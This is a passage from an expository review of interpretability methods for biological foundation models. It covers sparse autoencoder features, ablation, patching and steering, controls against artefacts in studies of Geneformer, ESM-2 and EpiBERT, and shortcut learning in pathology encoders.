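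This works for images. It is much harder with a list of gene activities, and Claye and colleagues devised a procedure for finding the genes behind a feature. They take a cell that strongly activates the feature and find the most similar cells that do not activate it at all. They then replace the first cell's genes one at a time with the values from a similar cell. A gene's score is the resulting fall in the feature's strength:

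score of gene = strength in the original cell − strength after replacing that gene

Averaging over ten strongly activated cells and three cells similar to each gives a ranking of genes. A program can then check whether the top-ranked genes belong together in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that links genes to biological processes. Because this ranking comes from experiments on the model, it is better evidence about the feature than a list of genes that are active in the same cells.

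Databases can only name features that match known biology. For the rest, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses guilt by association, grouping features whose top genes overlap and looking at which named features tend to be active alongside the unnamed ones. These associations hint at what an unnamed feature means, but two features can be active together without meaning the same thing.

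Language models can write descriptions on a much larger scale. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features of the protein model ESM-2, giving it a table of about 40 proteins with different levels of activation for each feature. They then tested each description by asking Claude to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. Descriptions were about as accurate for features that matched database entries poorly as for features that matched them well.

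This test is useful because a vague description would usually fail it. But Claude also saw database information about each new protein, and it predicted only the feature's highest activation anywhere in the protein. A description could therefore score well if it named the right protein family but was wrong about which part of the protein activates the feature.

Expert review is slower, and experts may disagree. For example, Metzger and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one doctor might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend recording such disagreements and asking reviewers for their reasons instead of taking a majority vote. Researchers still depend on experts for features that no existing category describes well, as *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody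 thermostability prediction* found in its search for features linked to the heat resistance of small antibodies.

Claye and colleagues showed an immunologist 20 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and 20 neurons from each model, without saying which was which. The immunologist could interpret more of the features than of the neurons, and the Gene Ontology analysis gave a similar result. But nearly half of the features could not be interpreted. Some of these may represent biology that nobody has described yet, and others may have no meaning.

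### Ablation, patching and steering

A good name describes what activates a feature, but not whether the output depends on it.

In the worked example, removing the glands feature leaves only nuclei, and the tumour probability falls from 0.83 to σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. Removing nuclei instead lowers it to σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. Glands matter more to this classifier, even though nuclei are the stronger feature on the tile. An auditor who lists only a tile's strongest features can easily miss the one that most affects the prediction.

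In a real network, the auditor subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and runs the remaining layers as usual:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

This keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the auditor passed on the edited reconstruction instead, the change in output would reflect both the edit and the reconstruction error.

The result also depends on what replaces the feature. Setting it to zero may create an activation unlike any the model normally produces. The feature's average strength is a less drastic replacement. If the gland feature averaged 1.5 across all tiles, this would give σ(0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.79, a much smaller fall than before. The two replacements measure different effects, so an audit needs to report which it used. A small effect can also mean that another feature carries the same information.

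Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with the corresponding activations from another. The auditor prepares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a patient's chart with a penicillin allergy and the same chart without it, then runs the model on both and saves the activations. Next, the auditor reruns the model on the chart without the allergy, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the other chart. If the model no longer recommends penicillin, that activation carried the information that changed the answer.

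The usual measure is the share of the difference that the patch restores. Say the model gives a non-penicillin drug a probability of 0.8 with the allergy and 0.1 without it, and the patch raises 0.1 to 0.6. The share is then

(0.6 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 71%

Repeating this at every layer and position shows which ones carry the information. An advantage over ablation is that the inserted activation comes from a real input. But the result applies to the difference between these two charts, and may not hold for a patient with another allergy or one whose notes mention the allergy in a different place.

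Steering adds or strengthens a feature, for example by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation:

x′ = x + s dᵢ

In the worked example, doubling glands from 2 to 4 raises the tumour probability to σ(2.6) ≈ 0.93.

Simon and Zou steered features in ESM-2 that respond to a repeating pattern in collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They gave the model a short sequence containing one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they strengthened any of three collagen features at the visible glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Three other features, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the steered position. This difference makes it much more likely that the collagen features represent the repeating pattern. Simon and Zou chose this example because the result was easy to measure, and they say that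 steering more complex biological properties remains difficult.

In genetics, *Decode-gLM* reports using a feature for antibiotic resistance to steer a DNA model towards a known resistance mutation in a bacterial gene.

Steering shows that a feature can change the output, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs, especially if the auditor strengthens the feature beyond its natural range. Ablating the feature on ordinary inputs tests this reliance more directly.

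### Comparing features with neurons in a protein model

Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* (*Nature Methods*, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons of autoencoder features with single neurons in biology. Simon and Zou used a small version of ESM-2 with about 8 million weights and six layers, each producing 320 numbers per amino acid. They ran 5 million protein sequences through the model, saved the activations after every layer, and trained 20 autoencoders per layer, each with 10,240 features and the older sparsity penalty. They kept the one whose features best matched known biology.

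The known biology came from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked binding sites, structural patterns and other parts of proteins. Simon and Zou tested 433 such concepts on 50,000 proteins and measured each match with an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is right when it activates) with recall (how much of the concept it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

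Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall to count a region as found if the feature activated anywhere in it. For example, one feature activates on two particular amino acids in a region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It activated in this region in all 45 test proteins, with no false positives, but on only 1.1% of the region's amino acids. Counting each amino acid separately would give an F1 of about 0.02, while their definition gives 1. This seems reasonable for a feature that marks a characteristic spot, but a high score does not mean that the feature covers the whole region.

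A match had to exceed 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other. In the best layer, 2,548 autoencoder features passed, compared with at most 46 neurons. Together, the features matched 143 concepts, while the neurons matched 15. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports 2,309 features instead of the preprint's 2,548, but gives the same figures for neurons and concepts.

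The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The 2,548 features are about 25% of the 10,240 total, and the 46 neurons are about 14% of 320. The researchers also selected the autoencoders for matching these concepts, but did not select the neurons this way. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive, because splitting one concept into many similar features would not raise the number of concepts.

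Repeating the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced no features that matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds still matched individual amino acids. The features that match these concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training, while an autoencoder can find amino-acid features without it.

Some apparent errors in feature activation were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature activates on a motif called the Nudix box, which Swiss-Prot marks in all but one of the proteins that strongly activate the feature. The remaining protein also has the motif, according to another database, InterPro. The feature therefore identified the motif accurately, although this does not show what ESM-2 uses the feature for. Most features remain unexplained, since Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of them across the layers.

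### Asking pathologists about an image encoder

Tissue images have no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, so in *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) asked pathologists about the features. They studied UNI, a pathology encoder trained on over 100 million tissue images, according to *UNIStainNet* (2026). They trained a TopK autoencoder on UNI's embeddings of colorectal tissue and built a tool, also called Histoscope, for viewing the features.

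According to its download page, mnhcorp's autoencoder, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, expands UNI's 1,024 numbers for each image patch to 49,152 features and keeps the 250 strongest. The encoder and decoder share one table of about 50 million weights, which halves the autoencoder's size. Only 0.5% of the features are active on any patch, but 250 is still far more than a pathologist could check for every patch on a slide.

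Histoscope ranks the features by how well each picks out a single diagnostic class, such as a type of tumour. It labels a feature monosemantic if it appears to have one meaning and polysemantic if it appears to have several. Two pathologists then judged panels of example images without seeing the tool's labels.

The raters judged 82% of the panels monosemantic overall. They agreed with the tool on all 50 features it had labelled monosemantic, but they also found a single meaning in 32 of the 38 it had labelled polysemantic. Together, that makes 82 of 88 features, or 93%, so the overall figure of 82% must come from a different count.

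Most of the 32 features each responded to one visible pattern that occurs in several diagnoses. Inflamed tissue, for example, can appear beside many kinds of tumour. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning without matching a diagnosis, and an audit that used only diagnostic labels would wrongly discard it as unclear.

This is good evidence that a sparse autoencoder can find patterns in UNI that pathologists recognise. But 88 features are fewer than 0.2% of the dictionary, and features that stand out in a ranking by diagnosis may be clearer than most. To measure what the autoencoder adds, pathologists would also need to judge panels for single numbers in UNI's embedding, as an immunologist did for neurons in Claye and colleagues' study. The panels also don't show whether any diagnostic tool depends on these features.

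### A complete audit of a chromatin model

A study of the chromatin model EpiBERT combines the search for features with ablation and steering. In *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions*, Javed and colleagues (2025) trained EpiBERT on DNA sequences and ATAC-seq data, which are laboratory measurements of which stretches of DNA are open in a given cell type. They trained it to fill in hidden parts of these measurements, and it can be trained further to predict gene activity.

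Much of the data for such models comes from cell lines, which are cells grown in laboratory dishes, but researchers also apply the models to tissue from the body. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether EpiBERT represents the difference between cell lines and tissue. Two other papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* and *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?*, appear to describe the same study, so their matching figures should count as one result.

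The researchers chose six sets of ATAC-seq data, with cell lines and tissue from blood, liver and lymph. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on EpiBERT's layers and gave each feature a Context Divergence Score. This is a t-statistic, which in its common form is

t = (mean in tissue − mean in cell lines) / standard error of the difference

A large positive or negative value means that the feature's strength differs between tissue and cell lines by more than its ordinary variation would explain. A Bonferroni correction accounted for the many features tested by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 5,000 features and a 5% error rate, for instance, each feature would need a p-value below 0.001%. The number of features that passed rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one.

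This shows that EpiBERT's activations differ between cell lines and tissue, increasingly so in later layers. Some difference was inevitable because the model's input includes ATAC-seq data, which already differ between the two, so the increase with depth is more interesting than the existence of the features. The score also cannot separate biology from other differences between the samples, such as laboratory preparation. Six datasets are a small basis for general claims about cell lines and tissue, however many stretches of DNA each contains.

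To interpret the features, the researchers compared the DNA regions that activate them with existing annotations, including the Gene Ontology. Tissue-specific features were associated with proteins that control cell identity, such as HNF4A in liver, SPI1 in blood and PAX5 in lymph. This makes a purely technical explanation less likely. However, these proteins distinguish liver from blood, not specifically tissue from cells grown in a dish. One possible explanation is that cells in a dish lose some of their normal identity, so a "liver" feature is stronger in real liver tissue.

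The researchers then ablated the features they had selected by this score. They report a Cohen's d of 1.79, which expresses the size of an effect in standard deviations:

d = difference between the means / standard deviation

By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 1.79 means a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 90% of the time. The ablation is evidence that EpiBERT's output depends on these features, which the scores and annotations could not establish. But d does not measure how large the change is biologically. An average change of 0.01 in a prediction would produce the same d if its standard deviation were 0.0056.

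Adding a direction to the model's activations moved its predictions from one setting towards the other, closing 11.2% of the gap between them. For example, if the model predicted 10 for a cell line and 20 for tissue, this steering would move the cell line prediction to about 11.1. The effect was 4.5 times as large as that of random steering, which implies that random steering closed about 2.5% of the gap. The chosen direction therefore has an effect beyond that of an arbitrary change to the activations.

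Nearly 89% of the gap remains, and it may involve features that the score did not select, information that the autoencoders failed to capture, or interactions that adding a single direction cannot reproduce. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* presents the result as a concrete way to adapt the model for use on tissue. That seems premature, since steering EpiBERT this way would still produce predictions much closer to those for a cell line than to those for tissue.

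## How can a real finding be told from an artefact?

A finding about a model is an artefact if it comes from the method, the data or some simpler property of the input rather than from what the researcher thinks the model has learned. Researchers guard against artefacts with controls, which typically repeat the analysis in a setting where the claimed explanation cannot be true. For example, the EpiBERT researchers steered the model in random directions. If the result looks the same in the control, it does not support the claim.

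Kendiukhov applied an unusually broad set of controls to scGPT and Geneformer in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (*BMC Genomics*, July 2026), running 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests on data from four cell types. The February preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, shares most of its experiments with the journal version, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

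### Reading a gene network from attention

Some genes produce proteins, called transcription factors, that raise or lower the activity of other genes. Biologists draw these relationships as a gene regulatory network, in which an arrow from gene A to gene B means A regulates B. Testing every possible arrow in the laboratory would take an enormous number of experiments, so researchers have tried to infer the network from single-cell models instead.

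Some researchers use the models' attention to look for regulatory links between genes. Each layer contains several attention heads. When a head updates the activations for one gene, it takes a weighted average of information from all the genes in the cell. Researchers average these weights over many cells to score every pair of genes, and hope that the highest-scoring pairs are real regulatory links.

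Kendiukhov checked the scores against TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. A separate check used CRISPR experiments, in which biologists turn one gene down or up and record which other genes change. The two checks can disagree, since a real link may have little visible effect if other genes compensate, and a gene may change because it lies several steps downstream of the altered gene.

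### Simple baselines and added value

Most of the CRISPR data came from K562, a leukaemia cell line in which biologists had turned genes down one at a time. For 280 of these genes, Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention to predict which other genes would change. These predictions had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for predictions from the correlation between two genes' activity, which needs no model.

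Even simpler measures did better. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell gave an AUC of 0.881. This ranking doesn't depend on which gene the biologists turned down, so it makes the same prediction for every experiment. It works because active, variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change after almost any disturbance. Because this baseline scores higher, an AUC of 0.704 is not by itself evidence of a regulatory network.

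A weaker score can still be useful if it contains information that the simple measures lack. To test for this, Kendiukhov trained one classifier on three properties of each gene (its average activity, its variance and how often it reads as zero) and another on the same properties plus the attention score. The first had an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation instead lowered it by 0.002. The result held for genes or experiments the classifiers had not seen, and with a more flexible type of classifier.

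A score can predict well above chance and still add nothing to other predictors. For example, if the attention score were just a gene's variance plus random noise, it would predict changes fairly well on its own, but it would not improve a classifier that already used the variance.

A null result like this could also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a real signal. The journal version therefore includes a positive control, which the preprint lacked. Kendiukhov simulated cells with a known regulatory network and applied the same procedure. Scores for pairs of genes raised the AUC by 0.45 to 0.52, while with shuffled labels the change was close to zero. The procedure can therefore detect a strong signal, but the control is less informative about weak ones, because Kendiukhov gave all the simulated genes the same variance, which made the simple measures useless. In real cells,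 a weak pairwise signal has to be detected on top of simple measures that already predict well.

### Removing confounders

A confounder is a property that affects both the score and the outcome, which makes them look related. Matching is one way to remove its effect. Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five that did not but had similar average activity, variance and frequency of zeros. Among these matched genes, attention's AUC fell to 0.609, and attention still added no predictive value beyond the simple properties.

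Another way is to predict the attention scores from the confounders and keep only what the prediction doesn't explain. This lowered attention's AUC for recovering TRRUST links from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of its advantage over chance, while correlation scores kept about 91% of theirs.

The outcome depends on what the researcher removes. The 76% loss came from removing properties of individual genes. When Kendiukhov removed the correlation between the two genes in each pair, the late layers kept 97% of their ability to recover TRRUST links. This result is hard to reconcile with the preprint's title, which says attention captures co-expression (the tendency of two genes to be active together). The evidence much better supports the journal version's full title, which makes the narrower claim that attention scores add nothing to gene-level features for predicting perturbation effects.

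### Ablation and its blind spot

Kendiukhov next tested whether Geneformer depends on the attention heads that seem to encode gene regulation. The version tested has 324 heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well their attention matched TRRUST, switched off the highest-ranked heads and remeasured the AUC for predicting CRISPR results.

| What Kendiukhov switched off | AUC afterwards |
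|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

The drop for the random heads was statistically significant, but none of the small drops for the top heads was. On these figures, the heads that best matched known regulation were the most dispensable.

An ablation can have no effect simply because the component was doing almost nothing on the inputs tested. Kendiukhov checked for this by measuring how much each ablation changed the model's activations and final outputs. Removing the top heads changed the final outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the ablations did disturb the model.

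However, this check may have missed a different problem, which is that some of the removed parts could not have affected the scores. The baseline AUC of 0.704 is the figure for attention scores from layer 13 (counting from 0), which suggests that the scores after ablation also came from that layer. If so, removing anything after layer 13's attention could not have changed them, because a network computes its layers in order. This would explain why the AUC stayed at exactly 0.704 when Kendiukhov removed every head in layer 14, and when he removed the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each gene separately) from layers 13 to 15. In the preprint, he reports that removing the feed-forward block from layer 8 did lower the AUC.

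The heads that match TRRUST best are mostly in late layers. Many of them may be too late in the model to affect the measurement, whereas a random set of 20 would include about 14 heads from layers 0 to 12. Late heads are also closer to the final outputs, which could account for the 23-fold difference. If this reading is right, the experiment provides little evidence about which heads are dispensable. An auditor should check both that an ablation changes something in the model and that it can affect the measured output.

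The journal version adds an experiment on scGPT in which the ablations do carry through to later layers. Kendiukhov switched off 20 of its 96 heads, either the top ones or a random set, and measured how well the remaining attention recovered TRRUST links. In immune tissue, the AUC fell by 0.039 for the top heads and by an average of 0.063 for random ones. In brain tissue, it fell by 0.101 for the top heads and 0.067 for random ones. All the differences between top and random heads were within the variation among random sets. The top heads were therefore no more important than others in scGPT, but not clearly less important, so only the Geneformer results support the stronger claim that they are less important.

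*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* supports the general warning about attention. The study examined a model that takes gene activity in the blood of people with ADHD as input. The genes with the most attention tended to matter least when the researchers disturbed the inputs, with correlations as low as −0.57. The study had a small group of patients and did not involve a foundation model.

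### Replication, and what survived

When biologists turned genes up instead of down in K562 cells, attention predicted the changes worse than correlation did, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.65. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention did better, with an AUC of 0.748 against 0.658 across 1,251 experiments. The RPE1 result alone could have misled a researcher into reporting that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses.

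The earlier controls show that attention beat correlation because it was a better proxy for the three simple properties. In RPE1, variance alone scored 0.866, the three properties together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001. T cells and neurons had only seven usable experiments each, so the main conclusion rests on the other two cell types.

Some of the structure in Geneformer's attention did survive. Its match with STRING, a database of protein interactions, was strongest in the first layer, with an AUC of 0.64, and declined in later layers. Its match with TRRUST rose with depth and peaked at 0.75 in layer 15. Kendiukhov labels this pattern exploratory, meaning it was not among the hypotheses set out for testing and needs confirmation on new data. In a further check, late-layer attention ranked the true targets above chance for each of nine transcription factors with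 enough known targets. But in RPE1, the average across 54 factors was only 0.559, close to chance.

To recover more of the network, Kendiukhov also proposes Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, which groups similar cells and computes scores within each group. Pooling cells of many types can blur a link that exists in only one of them. The journal version reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of known links in brain data. The preprint's supplement gives the same figure for simulated networks. The benefit on real models seems modest, since the supplement reports that AUC for Geneformer's real attention in brain cells rose by at most 0.06, and not at all at the layer that already did best.

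### When components back each other up

Researchers using ablation or activation patching usually test one component at a time and rank them by their effects. This works if the effects are additive, meaning that the effect of changing two components together equals the sum of their separate effects. But networks often contain components that duplicate each other, and then the ranking can be badly wrong.

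Suppose that two heads, A and B, both detect a penicillin allergy in a patient's chart, and that either one is enough to raise the score for a safe antibiotic from 0 to 8:

| Active heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 8 |
| Both | 8 |

Removing head A doesn't change the score, because head B takes over. Removing only B also has no effect. An auditor might conclude that neither head matters, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

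Activation patching produces the opposite error. The auditor starts from a chart without the allergy, where neither head is active, and inserts A's activation from the chart with the allergy. The score rises to 8, so A appears to account for 100% of the difference. Patching B alone has the same effect, so the two shares add up to 200%.

The gap between the total effect and the sum of the separate effects shows that something is wrong:

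R = total effect − (effect of A + effect of B)

Here R is 8 − 0 = 8 for ablation and 8 − 16 = −8 for patching. If the effects were additive, R would be zero. Calculating R takes only one extra experiment, in which the auditor changes both components together.

Shapley values divide the credit among components by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which the components could be switched on. Head A adds 8 if it comes before head B and 0 if it comes after, so its value is 4. B's value is also 4, and the two add up to the total of 8. If a third head, C, always contributes 2, single ablations would rank it above A and B, because removing either of those alone changes nothing. Shapley values would rank C last. Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each extra component, but researchers can estimate them from a sample.

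In the preprint, Kendiukhov measured R in 16 pairs of runs across three tissues, subtracted 1.96 standard errors from its size to allow for noise, and counted any remainder as real. There was a remainder in 10 of the 16 pairs, and the median was 72.5% of the total effect. Even under the mildest assumption about how components interact, the method could guarantee the order of only 6.7% of pairs of components. In simulations, Shapley values had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking, compared with 0.41 for single-component estimates. However, Kendiukhov acknowledges that the simulations had the theory's assumptions built in.

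Features from sparse autoencoders overlap in a similar way. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports that removing two related features together from Geneformer typically had 74% of the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and removing three had 59%.

Kendiukhov takes this to mean that features from the same biological pathway carry redundant information. But the only set of three features that mixed two pathways, DNA damage and cell division, overlapped just as much, at 56%. Those pathways are closely connected in cells, so the overlap could still reflect biology. It could also mean that large disturbances to Geneformer have diminishing effects whichever features they remove.

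### Annotation bias

Researchers often study the features they can name, because a feature linked to "DNA repair" is easier to write about than an unlabelled one. This creates annotation bias. If an auditor chooses features by their database labels, the model will appear to use known biology, whatever the unlabelled features do.

Kendiukhov had previously traced the effects of 30 features per layer in Geneformer, chosen from those with the most biological labels. The new study covered all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to measure. Kendiukhov set each feature to zero in 20 K562 cells and recorded which features changed in three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 links between features. The average feature had 343 links, but 72 features had more than 1,000.

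Of the 20 features with the most links, 8 had no label in the biological databases, including the third most connected. A study limited to labelled features would have missed all eight.

This 40% is close to what chance would produce, since about 46% of all the features traced had no label and 20 chosen at random would include about nine without one. The most connected features are therefore no less likely to have labels than the rest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* reports labels for 52.4% of features across all 18 layers, so missing labels are not peculiar to layer 5. The result shows that a label is a poor guide to how connected a feature is, but not that Geneformer relies mainly on undiscovered biology.

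Many of the links could also be due to chance. The average feature affected about 2.5% of the roughly 13,800 features it could have affected (three layers of 4,608). Kendiukhov counted a link when the change exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent across cells. If each of the 20 cells counts as one observation, random changes would exceed half a standard deviation about 4% of the time, before the consistency rule removed some. Chance can't explain all the links, because it would give similar numbers in each layer, and the number fell from 694,646 in the nearest layer to 255,823 in the furthest. Removing random directions of the same size would show how many links to expect from any disturbance.

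Labels and activity patterns can also mislead about what a feature does. Kendiukhov took 14 features from four layers that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and strengthened each in immature cells. For 9 of the 14, this shifted the model's output away from maturity on average. All three features in the last layer pushed the output towards maturity in every cell tested, but only by 0.001 to 0.0025 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

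This study is a preprint that builds on other work by the same author. An independent group would need to repeat the tracing before an auditor could rely on the details.

### Choosing the right comparison

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the Technical University of Berlin and Microsoft Research, studied the predictions of single-cell models instead of their attention. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from an output, such as the score for "B cell", and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs to each layer. Each gene receives a positive or negative share.

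Linear probes were first trained on frozen models to recognise types of blood and brain cells. The genes with the largest shares of a prediction matched known marker genes much better than a simple ranking of genes by activity, so the explanations beat a trivial baseline. For 22 subtypes of blood cell, the match was also better when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

In Cell2Sentence, a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names ordered from most to least active, most of the relevance fell on genes near the start of the list. The model may have learned a shortcut based on position, or the most active genes may simply be the most informative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that the pattern alone does not show which explanation is correct. An auditor would need a further test, such as moving a gene to another position without changing the rest of the list.

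They also compared closely related cell types that share marker genes. The shared markers had almost no relevance on their own, but often had substantial relevance when the researchers included interactions with other genes. A list that gives each important gene a single score would not show this difference.

To test predictions about perturbations, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained scGPT from scratch on these cells and combined it with STATE, a network that predicts the effects of perturbations. The combined model captured the main direction of the responses, but its average error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicted the mean perturbed cell.

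The researchers then tested whether the relevance scores pointed to the genes that each perturbed gene directly regulates. Because biologists know only part of a regulatory network, they revealed the links for just the six genes that changed most in each experiment. The scores recovered these links better than they recovered randomly chosen targets, and better than scores shuffled between experiments did, which many studies would have accepted as sufficient evidence.

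A stricter comparison uses a rewired network in which every gene keeps the same number of regulators and targets. For example, if A regulates X and B regulates Y, then in the rewired network A regulates Y and B regulates X. Some genes have many regulators, and an explanation that always picks those genes will beat random targets even if it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It should do just as well on the rewired network, because the same genes have many regulators there.

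None of the scores recovered the revealed links significantly better in the true network than in the rewired ones. The scores identified genes that tend to respond, but not the regulator responsible. When the researchers used the complete network instead, one version of the relevance scores did modestly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. In the K562 data, Kendiukhov found a similar effect in Geneformer's attention, whose AUC was 0.66 for the real TRRUST network and 0.63 for rewired ones.

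Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran the analysis on networks with random weights, because a network's architecture can produce patterns before any training. After 5 of the 20 rounds of training, the relevance scores recovered more regulatory links than the untrained networks did, but the model's predictions did not yet do so. This is good evidence that the scores reflected something learned. It comes from one model and a simple simulation, so it is a weak guide to how well the method would work on real cells.

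### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run similar tests on sparse autoencoders, mostly in language models. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that the features autoencoders found in random networks were about as easy to describe as those they found in trained networks. Standard measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

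A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different activations. The word "fever" produces a recognisable pattern even if the network has learned nothing about fever, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. In a pathology encoder with random weights, an autoencoder should likewise find features for purple or pale tiles. A feature with a clear name and good example images is therefore not evidence that the model learned the concept.

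One way to tell a real finding from an artefact is to test for properties that the input alone does not supply. Simon and Zou did this when they looked for Swiss-Prot concepts in a shuffled copy of ESM-2. The same control would be useful for an image encoder, since a random network could still preserve colour and texture but probably would not have a feature for a particular type of tumour.

A feature may also reflect one training run of the autoencoder rather than the model itself. The autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose used different seeds to train autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only around 30% of them were shared between runs.

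Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. If removing a feature changes a diagnosis, that result holds even if another training run would not have found the feature. But an auditor who finds no feature for the scanner cannot conclude that the encoder ignores the scanner, because another run might find one. Training several autoencoders and reporting which features recur would make such conclusions safer, but would take several times the compute.

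*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, the paper compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random instead of being learned. The partly random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). This control differs from training an autoencoder on a random network, because here the language model is trained and the autoencoder is partly random. An autoencoder that passes one of these controls could still fail the other.

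Autoencoders should also be compared with linear probes, which take less compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on autoencoder features and on the original activations, including in conditions where the features might be expected to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of data. The features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

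Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong task, because autoencoders are best at suggesting concepts that nobody has thought to label. This seems right. A hospital that already suspects its tumour detector responds to the scanner should therefore use a probe followed by an ablation. If it has no particular suspicion, it can use an autoencoder to propose candidates, which it should then test in the same way.

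## Can an audit find a shortcut and correct it without retraining?

Shortcut learning happens when a model comes to rely on a cue with no medical relevance. The model does well on test data from the same source, but may fail where the cue is missing or accompanies a different label. Badgeley and colleagues' 2019 network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays relied on the type of scanner (cited in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). Scanner type can predict fractures if, for example, emergency patients and outpatients go to different machines. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same kind of failure in chest X-ray models.

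To correct a shortcut without retraining, an auditor has to find the cue in the model's activations and remove it while keeping the information the model needs. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from pathology, where the cue is often the hospital that prepared the slide.

### Why pathology encoders record the hospital

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes visual differences between hospitals' slides to staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols. Encoders pick up these differences because their training rewards them for capturing any pattern that recurs, whether it is tumour cells or the shade of pink on one laboratory's slides.

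*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) measured the effect in 20 frozen pathology encoders. The study used 20,400 tiles from Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides, and classified each tile by a majority vote among the tiles with the most similar embeddings. The vote identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of 0.91 to 1.00, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 0.93 to 0.99. For Virchow2, the figures were 0.957 and 0.988. DINOv2-B, a general-purpose encoder trained on natural images, scored 0.912 for the hospital, so an encoder can pick up differences between hospitals without being trained on slides.

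Since all the encoders carry both kinds of information, Grisi and colleagues measured which dominates. For each tile, they compared two average distances: to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and to the five nearest with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. Their score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when tiles that share a diagnosis are closer. The median was 0.20 for Virchow2, −0.03 for UNI and −0.44 for Hibou-L, the lowest. Even for Virchow2, the score was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles. Encoders with higher medians lost less accuracy to shortcuts when Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on them.

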